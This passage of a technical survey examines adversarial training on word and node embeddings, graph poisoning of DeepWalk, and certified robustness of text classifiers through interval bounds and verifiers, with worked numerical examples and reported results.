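Their experiments fit this limit. All the error rates above are for unaltered text, and they did not test whether changing words could fool a classifier. The low adversarial loss on test reviews shows that the trained model resists the kind of embedding perturbations it was trained against, but it is not evidence about attacks that change the words themselves.

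The training could still give some protection, because a model whose prediction is stable throughout a region around *s* is also stable for any real text whose embeddings fall inside that region. But the region is small. A typical normalised embedding on IMDB has a length of about 16. If "good" and "bad" both have that length, they are about 15 apart after virtual adversarial training, and by the same rough estimate even the closest neighbour of "great" is about 9 away. With ε = 5, a perturbation can't cover either distance, even if it changes only one word. If it is spread evenly over an average review, each word moves by only 0.3. An attacker who swaps words instead moves a few embeddings a long way and leaves the rest unchanged.

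### Perturbations that point towards words

Since the perturbed embeddings match no words, it is also hard to tell what the adversary has done to a text. Sato and colleagues tried to fix this by allowing each embedding to move only along directions that lead to other words. For the word in position *t*, with embedding *w*⁽ᵗ⁾, the direction towards word *k* is a vector of length 1, and the perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

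$$d_k^{(t)} = \frac{w_k - w^{(t)}}{\|w_k - w^{(t)}\|_2}, \qquad r\big(\alpha^{(t)}\big) = \sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)}\, d_k^{(t)}$$

The adversary now chooses the weights α instead of the perturbation itself. It maximises the loss subject to ‖α‖ ≤ ε, again with a single gradient step:

$$\alpha^{(t)} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g^{(t)}}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g^{(t)} = \nabla_{\alpha^{(t)}}\,\ell$$

where ℓ is the loss on the perturbed text and *g* joins the gradients for all positions. Each entry of the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as the embedding moves towards one particular word, so the words with the largest positive weights are the most harmful ones to move towards. Computing directions between all pairs of words would be too expensive, so Sato and colleagues use only about ten nearest neighbours of each word. In a space of 256 dimensions, this leaves the adversary at most ten independent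 directions per word.

They expected such a strong restriction to reduce accuracy, but it mostly didn't. These are their test errors, with the unrestricted method re-implemented in the same code:

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial, any direction | Adversarial, towards words | Virtual adversarial, any direction | Virtual adversarial, towards words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% | 5.69% | 5.66% |
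| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% | 5.66% | 5.18% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% | 11.80% | 11.68% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% | 14.26% | 14.12% |
| DBpedia | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.93% |

On IMDB, the restriction changed the result for no more than about ten reviews in 25,000. The gains on Elec and Rotten Tomatoes are larger, and Sato and colleagues infer that the directions of real words carry useful information. They may be right, but they used a radius of 15 for their own method and 5 for the unrestricted one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the directions.

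Restricting the adversary made the perturbations easier to read. In one positive review, the restricted adversary moved "better" towards "worse". The unrestricted perturbations barely lined up with any word, and one most closely matched replacing the end-of-text marker with "Analyze". The first example also shows a risk, because a review may no longer be positive once "better" becomes "worse", but training still uses the original label.

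### Does the perturbation land on a word?

The perturbed embedding almost never lands on a word. For that to happen, the adversary would have to give that word a weight exactly equal to its distance and every other word a weight of zero, and the method requires neither. Suppose an embedding sits at (0, 0) and has neighbours at (2, 0) and (0, 4). If the gradient is (3, −4) and ε is 1, the weights are 0.6 and −0.8, so the embedding moves to (0.6, −0.8), partly towards the first neighbour and partly away from the second. No word lies at that point or on the straight line leading to it. A reader who looked only at the largest weight would wrongly conclude that the adversary had replaced the word with its first neighbour.

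To obtain a real text, Sato and colleagues find the word with the largest perturbation and replace it with the neighbour that it moved towards. Some of these texts fool the classifier. For example, changing "this" to "that" in a scathing review turned the prediction from negative to positive. The substitution is an input-space attack, but the perturbation only identifies a candidate text, which still has to be tested on the classifier. Sato and colleagues show successful examples but don't report how often the substitution succeeds.

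Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, found that with the best settings for each method, perturbed embeddings tended to stay closer to the original word than to any other. They also used a language model to measure how plausible the perturbed reviews were. Its perplexity, which is higher for less likely text, was 117.93 on the original reviews, 122.53 after unrestricted perturbations and 123.86 after perturbations towards words. The restriction therefore made the reviews slightly less plausible than unrestricted perturbations did, perhaps because it needed the larger radius and still let the adversary change every word.

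Barham and Feizi's version perturbs only a quarter of the words in each review and moves each towards a single neighbour. This lowered the perplexity to 119.02. They conclude that more realistic adversarial examples regularise better, but their error rates don't support this. The two earlier methods both had an error of 6.42% on IMDB, and theirs had 6.46%.

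## How did Dai and colleagues carry the method over to graphs?

Graphs are as discrete as text, so Quanyu Dai, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Network Embedding*, borrowed the solution from text and perturbed the learned vectors that stand for nodes. They wanted to reduce overfitting and to make the vectors more robust to the noise in real networks. (Hanjun Dai, the first author of *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, is a different researcher, and that paper attacks graph neural networks by adding and deleting edges.)

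Earlier researchers had regularised node vectors with generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are trained against each other. Those methods push the vectors as a whole towards a smooth distribution. Perturbing each vector is simpler and acts locally.

### How DeepWalk learns a vector for each node

Network embedding gives each node of a graph a short vector, so that nodes with similar surroundings get similar vectors. A simple classifier can then use the vectors to make predictions, such as the subject of a paper in a citation graph. Dai and colleagues built on DeepWalk, which Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014) adapted from a method for learning word embeddings.

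DeepWalk takes random walks from each node, moving at every step to a randomly chosen neighbour. It treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. A window slides along the walk, and DeepWalk pairs the node at the window's centre (the target) with each of the other nodes in the window (the contexts). In the walk A–B–C–D–E, with a window that reaches two steps each way, the target C has the contexts A, B, D and E, so A and C form a pair even if no edge joins them.

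Each node *i* has two vectors, *u*ᵢ for when it is the target and *u*′ᵢ for when it is a context. Perozzi and colleagues trained them with a tree of binary decisions. Dai and colleagues used a common alternative called negative sampling, which contrasts every real pair with *K* random ones:

$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{(i,j)}\Big[\log\sigma(u'_j\cdot u_i) + \sum_{m=1}^{K}\log\sigma(-u'_{n_m}\cdot u_i)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

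Θ stands for all the vectors, and *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the randomly drawn nodes. The sigmoid function σ turns a dot product into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the pair came from a walk. The first term pulls the vectors of real pairs together, and the second pushes those of random pairs apart.

This model has no encoder. Perozzi and colleagues describe the node vectors as a matrix of "free parameters", and edges affect them only through the pairs that the walks produce. Finding out how an extra edge changes the vectors requires sampling new walks and training again.

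Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* that the sampling step also makes it impossible to take the gradient of the loss with respect to an edge. They got around this by replacing the walks with a matrix formula, but gradients still predicted the loss poorly. Across 20,000 possible edge changes in Cora, a graph of papers and citations, their gradient-based estimate had a correlation of only 0.11 with the actual loss, compared with 0.90 for an estimate designed for whole edge changes.

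### A perturbation that depends on how well nodes are connected

Perturbing the vectors avoids these difficulties, because the loss is smooth in Θ. The adversary takes one normalised gradient step, and training adds the loss at the perturbed vectors to the ordinary loss:

$$n = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\quad g=\nabla_\Theta L(\Theta) \qquad\qquad \min_\Theta\; L(\Theta)+\lambda L(\Theta+n)$$

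The constant λ weights the second term. The method is the labelled version of the one Miyato and colleagues used for text, except that the "label" of a pair is whether it came from a walk or from random sampling. Each update takes two backward passes, one at Θ and one at Θ + *n*.

Dai and colleagues made one change for graphs. If two nodes are closely connected, a large perturbation could make them look unrelated, so they shrink it for such pairs. For nodes *i* and *j*, they multiply the perturbation by a scale factor:

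$$\Phi_{ij} = 1-\frac{M_{ij}}{\max(M)}$$

*M*ᵢⱼ measures how much more likely than chance a short walk is to lead from one node to the other, with negative values set to zero. The pair with the highest score gets no perturbation, and a pair with a score of zero gets the full perturbation.

Suppose that *u*ᵢ and *u*′ⱼ are both (1, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the model gives the pair a probability of 0.88, and the loss for a real pair is 0.13. The gradient points directly away from *u*′ⱼ, so an adversary with ε = 0.5 moves *u*ᵢ to about (0.65, 0.65). The probability falls to 0.78 and the loss nearly doubles, to 0.24. If *M*ᵢⱼ is 80% of the maximum, then Φ is 0.2, so *u*ᵢ moves only to (0.93, 0.93) and the loss rises to 0.14.

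The scale factor uses the graph to set how far a vector may move, but the direction still comes from the gradient alone. The scale factor doesn't identify which positions a change of edges could produce.

The loss also does not fix the length of the vectors, so training can weaken the perturbation by making them longer, as it can with unnormalised word embeddings.

### Moving a node towards its neighbours

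A perturbed node vector is as hard to interpret as a perturbed word embedding. Dai and colleagues therefore adapted the restriction that Sato and colleagues had used for text, and allowed each vector to move only along the directions to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. They used five neighbours and a radius of 5, so the adversary can move each 128-dimensional vector in at most five independent directions. But the radius limits only the weights on these directions, not the perturbation itself. If all five directions nearly coincide, equal weights can produce a perturbation about 5 × √5, or 11.2, long.

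One can then describe the perturbation as making node *i* more like node *k*, as if *k* had partly replaced it. This is easier to picture than an arbitrary shift, but it is less like a real attack than the same idea is in text. An attacker can replace "better" with "worse" in a review, and the classifier will look up the embedding of "worse", but no one can swap a paper in a citation graph for its neighbour in this way. An attacker could give paper *i* some of paper *k*'s citations, but DeepWalk would then have to relearn all the vectors, and *u*ᵢ might not end up on the line between the two papers' old positions.

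### How much did accuracy improve?

Before doing any adversarial training, Dai and colleagues tested whether perturbing ordinary DeepWalk vectors made node classification less accurate. On Cora, with a radius of 2.0, random perturbations lowered accuracy by 3.35% and adversarial ones by 16.25%. DeepWalk's vectors are therefore vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, as images and word embeddings are, but the test did not show whether an outsider could perturb them in this way.

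They then compared DeepWalk with and without adversarial training on two tasks. For link prediction, they hid 20% of the edges, learned vectors from the rest and tested whether the vectors could distinguish the hidden edges from pairs of nodes that have no edge. For node classification, they predicted the subject of papers in Cora and Citeseer, another citation graph, and the category of pages in Wiki, a graph of linked web pages. These are the average gains over DeepWalk:

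| Task | Any direction | Towards neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Link prediction | 4.62% | 4.60% |
| Node classification, Cora | 5.06% | 2.35% |
| Node classification, Citeseer | 6.45% | 4.50% |
| Node classification, Wiki | 5.21% | 2.62% |

The gains are relative, so a 5.06% gain on an accuracy of 75% would be 3.8 percentage points. Restricting the directions made no difference to link prediction, but it removed about half of the gain in classification on Cora and Wiki. Sato and colleagues had found almost no such loss for text.

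In *Understanding and Improvement of Adversarial Training for Network Embedding*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2021) later reported much smaller gains. They ran the unrestricted method on the same three graphs and averaged the accuracy over 18 settings, in which the classifier was trained on between 1% and 90% of the labels. Adversarial training raised DeepWalk's average from 74.55% to 75.14% on Cora (a relative gain of 0.8%), from 51.76% to 53.14% on Citeseer (2.7%) and from 57.81% to 57.83% on Wiki (under 0.1%).

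For link prediction, they measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a hidden edge gets a higher score than a pair without an edge. Random guessing gives 0.5. Adversarial training raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.647 on Cora and lowered it from 0.528 to 0.520 on Citeseer. Across four graphs, the average relative gain was 1.7%. The two papers used different training settings, and a stronger baseline in the second may account for much of the difference in results. The benefit seems to depend heavily on how well ordinary DeepWalk is tuned.

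### Perturbing the parameters themselves

Du and colleagues also questioned what the method does. Perturbing an image changes a function's input but not its parameters, so training on the perturbed image makes the function smoother around the original. In DeepWalk, the node vectors are the trained parameters, and Θ + *n* doesn't correspond to any node in the graph. Du and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, a smoother function, can't apply.

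Node embeddings in DeepWalk are parameters, as word embeddings are in a text classifier. One can think of DeepWalk as a function that takes a pair of nodes and returns a probability, and training on perturbed vectors makes that function more stable. But an attacker who adds an edge to the graph changes the data from which DeepWalk learns its embedding table, so every row may change. Swapping one word for another in a text only makes the classifier read a different row of the same table.

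Du and colleagues proposed instead that the method works because it improves the optimisation. Their first theorem writes out the update for gradient descent with learning rate η:

$$\Theta_{t+1}=\Theta_t-\eta\big[\nabla L(\Theta_t)+\lambda\nabla L(\Theta_t+n_t)\big]$$

This follows directly from the objective if one treats *n*ₜ as a constant. Training adds the ordinary gradient to a gradient taken at a nearby point where the loss is higher. (The analysis leaves out the scale factor Φ.)

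Training has usually just come from a point where the loss was higher. Du and colleagues argue that near convergence, or wherever the loss is almost flat, the worst perturbation approximately undoes the last update:

$$n_t\approx\Theta_{t-1}-\Theta_t \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \Theta_{t+1}\approx\Theta_t-\eta\big[\nabla L(\Theta_t)+\lambda\nabla L(\Theta_{t-1})\big]$$

The result resembles momentum, a standard technique that adds a fraction μ of the previous update to the current one, so that training keeps moving through flat regions. If Δₜ is the direction of the update at step *t*, momentum uses

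$$\Delta_t=\nabla L(\Theta_t)+\mu\Delta_{t-1}=\nabla L(\Theta_t)+\mu\nabla L(\Theta_{t-1})+\mu^2\nabla L(\Theta_{t-2})+\dots$$

and the first two terms have the same form as the adversarial update.

### Does the momentum argument hold?

The argument depends on a second theorem with two conditions. The gradient must not change too fast, so that the difference between the gradients at two successive steps is at most *l* times the distance between them. The gradient must also be small, with a length of at most δ. Then, to a first-order approximation,

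$$\Big|\max_{\|n\|\le\varepsilon}L(\Theta_t+n)-L(\Theta_{t-1})\Big|\le(1+\lambda\eta l)\,\varepsilon\delta+\eta(1+\lambda)\,\delta^2.$$

When δ is small, the worst loss nearby is therefore close to the loss one step earlier. Du and colleagues infer that the worst perturbation leads back to the earlier point, but the theorem doesn't show this. It only compares two values of the loss, and many points in a flat region have nearly the same loss. With ε = 0.9, δ = 0.01, η = 0.001 and both λ and *l* equal to 1, the bound is about 0.009. To first order, no perturbation of length 0.9, in any direction, could change the loss by more than that anyway. In the proof, returning to the earlier point is only a sufficient condition for the two losses to match.

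The lengths don't match either, because updates shrink as training converges while the adversary's radius stays the same. Suppose the loss is ½θ², with a single parameter θ, and training has just moved θ from 1.0 to 0.9. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 moves it back to exactly 1.0, as the argument requires. But when training later moves θ from 0.10 to 0.09, the same adversary moves it to 0.19, ten times as far as the last update.

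In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the perturbation must have been far larger than the last training update. They used a radius of 0.9 on Cora with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1. For the last update to be 0.9 long, the sum of the two gradients would need a length of 900, which is far too steep for a flat region. The adversarial gradient points roughly back the way training came, so the perturbation resembles momentum in direction but not in size.

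Momentum also includes gradients from more than one step back. With μ = 0.9, a common choice, the weights on all past gradients add up to 9, and the most recent gradient contributes only 0.9 of that. Du and colleagues drop the older gradients on the grounds that μ² may be small, but here it is 0.81.

Another way to understand the extra term is to expand the perturbed loss around Θ:

$$L(\Theta+n)\approx L(\Theta)+\varepsilon\|\nabla L(\Theta)\|_2$$

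The method thus penalises regions where the loss is steep, so training favours vectors around which the loss stays low. Du and colleagues note that computer vision researchers later perturbed parameters for the same reason, to find flat minima that generalise better. This explanation doesn't depend on the perturbation matching the last update.

### Flat sigmoids and the comparison with momentum

Momentum would be useful if DeepWalk often got stuck in flat regions, and Du and colleagues argue that the sigmoid causes this. The pull on a real pair is proportional to 1 − σ, where σ is the sigmoid of the pair's dot product. This factor is 0.5 at a dot product of 0 but only 0.007 at 5, which makes the pull about 75 times weaker.

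For a simpler relative of DeepWalk called LINE, they calculate the value of σ that minimises the loss for two linked nodes with *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ edges:

$$\sigma^*_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+K d_i d_j/D}$$

where *D* is the sum of the number of edges over all nodes. In a graph with 3,000 edges, *D* is 6,000. With *K* = 4, two linked nodes with three edges each have an optimal value of 0.994. Most nodes in real networks have few edges, and Du and colleagues estimate that in a typical network of this size with 1,000 nodes, more than 80% of linked pairs have an optimal value above 0.9.

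This shows that most linked pairs end up where the sigmoid is nearly flat, but not that they are stuck there. For such a pair, 0.994 is the best value, and gradients should vanish at an optimum. The trained vectors provide better evidence. On Cora and Wiki, adversarial training made the vectors of linked nodes much more similar than ordinary DeepWalk did. Du and colleagues scaled the vectors to the same length before comparing them, so longer vectors can't explain the difference.

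They also trained DeepWalk with momentum and with the adversarial method to see whether the results matched. The table shows average accuracy over the 18 settings. For the last row, they replaced the sigmoid with a sine-based function, which has much smaller flat regions. SGD is plain stochastic gradient descent, and Adam is an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

| Training method | Cora | Citeseer | Wiki |
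|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 74.55% | 51.76% | 57.81% |
| DeepWalk with momentum | 76.32% | 51.56% | 56.87% |
| Adversarial, SGD | 74.48% | 51.47% | 56.71% |
| Adversarial, Adam | 75.14% | 53.14% | 57.83% |
| Adversarial, sine function | 76.93% | 54.87% | 59.14% |

Du and colleagues point out that momentum and adversarial training with SGD give comparable results. On Citeseer and Wiki, the averages are within 0.2 points of each other, but neither method beats ordinary DeepWalk, so those graphs show no gain for the experiment to explain. On Cora, momentum helped by 1.8 points and adversarial training with SGD didn't help.

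The averages also hide some large differences. With 1% of the labels on Cora, momentum reached 63.32% and the adversarial method 55.06%. With 90%, the adversarial method led by 85.42% to 83.51%. The learning rates may be partly responsible, since Du and colleagues tuned them to values between 0.03 and 0.45 for momentum but kept the rate at 0.001 for the adversarial method.

When Dai and colleagues trained the adversarial method with Adam, it beat ordinary DeepWalk by 1.4 points on Citeseer, although the optimiser may account for some of that gain. Adam already keeps a running average of past gradients, which is a form of momentum, so the perturbation should add little there if momentum is all it supplies.

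The best evidence for the flat-sigmoid theory is that the sine function improved the adversarial method by 1.3 to 1.8 points on every graph. Even this test changed several things at once, because the new function also has learned weights and normalises its inputs. The momentum theory plausibly explains part of the effect, but the experiments don't show that it identifies the main cause.

### Does any of this make DeepWalk robust?

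In the 2019 paper's experiments, Dai and colleagues perturbed vectors and never changed edges adversarially. They removed edges only for link prediction, where they hid a random sample and measured how well the vectors could recover it, not how well the vectors withstood an attack. Dai, Shen and other colleagues called the 2021 journal version *Adversarial training regularization for negative sampling based network embedding*, and "regularization" more accurately describes what the experiments measured.

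The training objective and a real attack also differ in form. Write *L*(*G*, Θ) for the loss of the vectors Θ on a graph *G*. The adversary in training solves the first problem below, and an attacker who changes edges solves the second:

$$\max_{\|n\|\le\varepsilon} L(G,\Theta+n) \qquad\qquad \max_{G'} L\big(G',\Theta^*(G')\big),\quad \Theta^*(G')=\arg\min_{\Theta}L(G',\Theta)$$

Adversarial training keeps the graph fixed and moves the vectors to where the loss is highest. Bojchevski and Günnemann study what happens when the graph itself is changed and the vectors are then learned by minimizing the new loss. They call this a poisoning attack because the damage happens before the model learns. The reachable set is the set of vectors that DeepWalk could learn from slightly altered graphs, and adversarial training does not search that set or estimate how far it extends.

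Such attacks do work on ordinary DeepWalk. Bojchevski and Günnemann removed 500 edges, retrained the version with negative sampling and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score fell by 4.71% on Cora, where 500 edges are 6.3% of the total, and by 11.47% on Citeseer, where they are 13.6%. Removing the 500 most central edges instead lowered the score by only 1.22% and 2.33%.

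Adversarial training could still help against these attacks indirectly. A model that overfits less may rely less on any particular edge and fit less of the noise, including pairs produced by false edges. But a flatter loss doesn't by itself stop the vectors from moving. If an altered edge adds a small slope *a* to a loss of ½*h*θ², the minimum moves by *a*/*h*, so retraining moves the parameter further when the loss is flatter (smaller *h*).

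Only an experiment can show which effect is larger, and the main studies of edge attacks on DeepWalk didn't test the adversarially trained version. Bojchevski and Günnemann attacked standard models. Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, later tested nine embedding methods, including DeepWalk, against 14 ways of adding, deleting and rewiring edges. They didn't train any of the methods on perturbed vectors.

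## When does robustness around a representation imply robustness to real inputs?

Robustness around a representation implies robustness to real inputs if the region under test contains every representation that an attacker could produce. For an input *x*, those representations form the reachable set

$$R(x)=\{h(x') : x'\in A(x)\}$$

where *h* is the encoder and *A*(*x*) is the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for *x*. Adversarial training on representations uses a different set, the ball of all vectors within a distance ε of *h*(*x*). If the ball contains the reachable set, the worst loss in the ball is at least as high as the worst loss on any permitted input:

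$$\max_{x'\in A(x)} L\big(g(h(x')),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(h(x)+r),y\big)$$

If a ball around a representation contains every vector that the permitted inputs can produce, a model that classifies every vector in the ball correctly also classifies every permitted input correctly. Wong and Kolter (2017) built an image defence on this argument in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They take the set of last-layer outputs that permitted pixel changes can produce, enclose it in a larger region, and check the whole region. The check catches every attack within the permitted pixel change, but it also flags some harmless images.

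If part of the reachable set lies outside the ball, the inequality can fail, and robustness in the ball doesn't guarantee robustness to inputs whose representations lie outside it. Failing the test is inconclusive in either case, because there may be no input that produces the vector that fooled the model.

### One word and two substitutes

Suppose an encoder maps each word to a single number. The original word maps to 0, and an attacker may replace it with a word that maps to 0.4 or one that maps to 1.2. A ball of radius 0.5 around the original word runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so it contains only the nearer substitute.

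Model A makes mistakes only below −0.3, so it fails the ball test even though it handles both substitutes correctly. Model B passes the test because it makes mistakes only above 1.0, but it gets the word at 1.2 wrong.

Widening the radius to 1.2 includes both substitutes, so model B now correctly fails. Model A still fails. An interval from 0 to 1.2, which extends only as far as the words do, gives the right answer for both. But it would wrongly fail a model C that makes mistakes only between 0.6 and 0.9, where there are no words.

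| Model | Makes mistakes | Ball of radius 0.5 | Ball of radius 1.2 | Interval 0 to 1.2 | Real substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below −0.3 | fails | fails | passes | safe |
| B | above 1.0 | passes | fails | fails | fooled |
| C | from 0.6 to 0.9 | passes | fails | fails | safe |

The image classifiers in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* may resemble model A, since they were robust to input perturbations but not to small perturbations of their hidden layers.

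False alarms during training can reduce accuracy. Suppose a word with the opposite meaning is at −0.4. Model A is right to change its answer there, but adversarial training with a radius of 0.5 penalises it for doing so. If the embeddings can move, training may push the two words apart, as it did with "good" and "bad". If they are fixed, the model can't avoid the penalty and still classify both words correctly.

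### How large must the ball be?

For text, a ball that contains the whole reachable set is often too large to be useful. The average IMDB review is 239 words long. If each word has a substitute at a distance of 9, which is roughly how far "great" was from its closest neighbour in the classifier that Miyato and colleagues trained, then replacing *k* words moves the concatenated embedding vector by 9√*k*. Replacing all 239 moves it by about 139, while Miyato and colleagues used a radius of 5.

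A ball of radius 139 would contain every version of the review, but it would also contain reviews with about 85 words replaced by words at a distance of 15, roughly the distance between "good" and "bad". No accurate classifier could give the same answer throughout such a ball. The ball is also the wrong shape, because the adversary could use the entire radius to move one word far beyond any of its substitutes.

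Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured this trade-off for whole sentences. One of their classifiers recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. Both take a sentence as a vector of 30 numbers. Around each training sentence from the class of interest, the researchers drew a cube in which each number could change by up to ε. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout each cube. They also generated variants of the sentences, using typos, altered words and some machine-written paraphrases, and counted how many fell inside the cubes.

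| Region | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes were easy to verify but contained almost no other sentences. Only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings of the medical questions fell inside one of these cubes.

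For the last row, Casadio and colleagues drew each box around a sentence and several of its rewordings. On the medical questions, the verifier verified ten times as many of these boxes as larger cubes, although the boxes' average volume was about 200 times that of the cubes. The shape of a region therefore matters as well as its size. The counts of rewordings somewhat favour the boxes, because similar algorithms generated the rewordings used to draw the boxes and those used to test them.

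### Why the radius has no meaning by itself

As with word embeddings, multiplying any representation by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the model's output unchanged, but a ball of radius ε then covers only a tenth of its former range in every direction. In the example with one word, the substitutes move to 4 and 12, and model A makes mistakes only below −3, so it now passes the test at a radius of 0.5 with the same answers as before. Normalising the embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did, rules out this change of scale but doesn't determine which substitutes lie within the radius.

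To interpret ε, one needs to know how far a change to the input can move the representation. A Lipschitz condition gives a limit:

$$\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2\le K\,\|x'-x\|_2 \quad\text{for every permitted } x'$$

If an attacker can move the input by at most η, the representation moves by at most *K*η, so a ball of radius *K*η contains the reachable set. A model that is robust within ε of the representation is therefore robust to permitted inputs within ε/*K* of *x*. With *K* = 20 and ε = 1, the guarantee covers input changes of length up to 0.05. Multiplying the representation by 10 also multiplies *K* by 10, so ε must be 10 times larger to cover the same input changes.

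It is hard to prove that *K* is small for a deep network. One safe method is to multiply together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. If ten layers can each at most double a vector's length, this gives *K* = 1,024, even if no input change is doubled at every layer. Wong and Kolter found that these layer-by-layer bounds are typically looser than their own by many orders of magnitude.

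For text and graphs, the relevant distance is how far a single substitution or added edge moves the representation. This distance is easy to compute for word embeddings, because the embedding table contains the vectors of all permitted substitutes.

### What a gradient search leaves open

Even if the ball contains the reachable set, a gradient search doesn't prove that the model is robust. The search returns one vector, and the loss there is only a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. That worst loss is at least as high as the loss on any real input, but the loss found by the search may be much lower than the loss a real substitute would cause. In the one-word example, if the loss at 0 rises gently to the left, a search that starts there follows the slope to −0.5 and never evaluates the substitute at 0.4.

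Random testing is even less conclusive. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked BERT, a language model, after training it to classify IMDB reviews. They found a successful word substitution attack for 89.9% of the reviews they tried. Yet they estimated that, for about 91% of reviews, the model still correctly classified more than nine in ten versions with random word substitutions.

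Proving robustness requires an upper bound on the worst loss. If that bound is below the loss needed to change the label, no permitted input can change it.

### Enclosing the substitutes in a box

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation to compute robustness bounds for text classifiers. The attacker can replace every word at once, each with one of up to eight close neighbours in a vector space where antonyms are far apart.

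1. For each word, find the lowest and highest value of every embedding entry among the word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all of their embeddings.
2. Carry the ranges through each layer. If a unit computes a weighted sum *a*·*z* + *b*, and the entries of *z* have ranges with centres *c* and half-widths *w*, the result has centre *a*·*c* + *b* and half-width |*a*|·*w*. For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, apply the function to both ends of the range. For a product, take the lowest and highest of the four products of the ends.
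3. At the output, check whether the correct label wins even in the worst case that the ranges allow.

The box contains the reachable set by construction, so nobody has to choose a radius, but it can also contain many points that no input reaches. Suppose that a word has the embedding (0, 0), its substitutes have (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the model is right whenever the score 1 + *z*₁ − *z*₂ is positive. The score is 1 for all three words. But the box runs from 0 to 2 in both entries, so the score ranges from −1 to 3 over the box. The check fails because the score is negative at points such as (0, 2), which is not the embedding of any of the three words.

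Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by passing each embedding through a learned layer before they draw the box. In the example, a layer that computes *z*₁ − *z*₂ and *z*₁ + *z*₂ would map the words to (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4). The new box has no width in its first entry, so the score is exactly 1 and the check succeeds. Without this layer, or with the layer after the box, they couldn't train a convolutional network that was certifiably robust on more than 52.2% of their development reviews.

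Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and its upper bound. The boxes start small and grow to full size, and Jia and colleagues lost 5 points of certified accuracy when they used full-size boxes from the start. These are their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
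| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The attack is a genetic algorithm that can miss a successful substitution, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. True robust accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the network trained with interval bounds, but it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2% for the network trained with randomly substituted reviews. The certificates are therefore of little use for a model that wasn't trained for them.

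Training for this robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. But certifying the 1,000 reviews took only 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

The certificate covers only the listed substitutes, not inserted words, deleted words, or unlisted synonyms.

### Why a robust model can fail the check

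Yang and colleagues point out that a model can be fooled by perturbed embeddings and still be robust to word substitutions, because the vectors that fool it may not correspond to any real words. Model C is an example of this.

The later layers add more impossible vectors. Wong and Kolter, for example, replace each ReLU with a region that is easier to search. If a ReLU's input can range from −1 to 1, their region allows an output of up to 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0, so the verifier has to consider activations that no input produces. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) describes this as part of a "convex relaxation barrier", a gap between a network's actual robustness and what such verifiers can prove.

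Casadio and colleagues ran a second verifier that doesn't use such approximations. It verified 37.96% of the larger cubes around medical questions, compared with 5.00% for the first verifier. About a third of the cubes were therefore false alarms caused only by the first verifier's approximations.

For text, one can avoid both problems by testing every combination of real-word substitutions, if the attacker may change only a few words. A sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each has only about 147,000 versions with at most three changes. Yang and colleagues used this method on BERT and found that 61.52% of the IMDB reviews they sampled were robust to every change of up to three words. They found a successful attack on each of the others. But a proof for one review took 1.8 hours on average, and they reported no IMDB results for four changes because of the time required. On a task with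 much shorter texts, judging whether one sentence follows from another, only 6.42% of examples were robust to every change of up to four words.

A region larger than the reachable set can still be useful for training. In *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, the adversary searches such a relaxed region for points that make verification fail, and the network trains on them. This is adversarial training on representations, but the region contains the whole reachable set, whereas an arbitrary ball may miss part of it. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 78.4% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified robustness of 60.5%.

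### Certificates for larger models

Most certificates for text still apply to small models. The deterministic methods that Casadio and colleagues surveyed worked on models with up to about a million parameters, while methods that give a guarantee only with high probability worked on models with up to about a billion.

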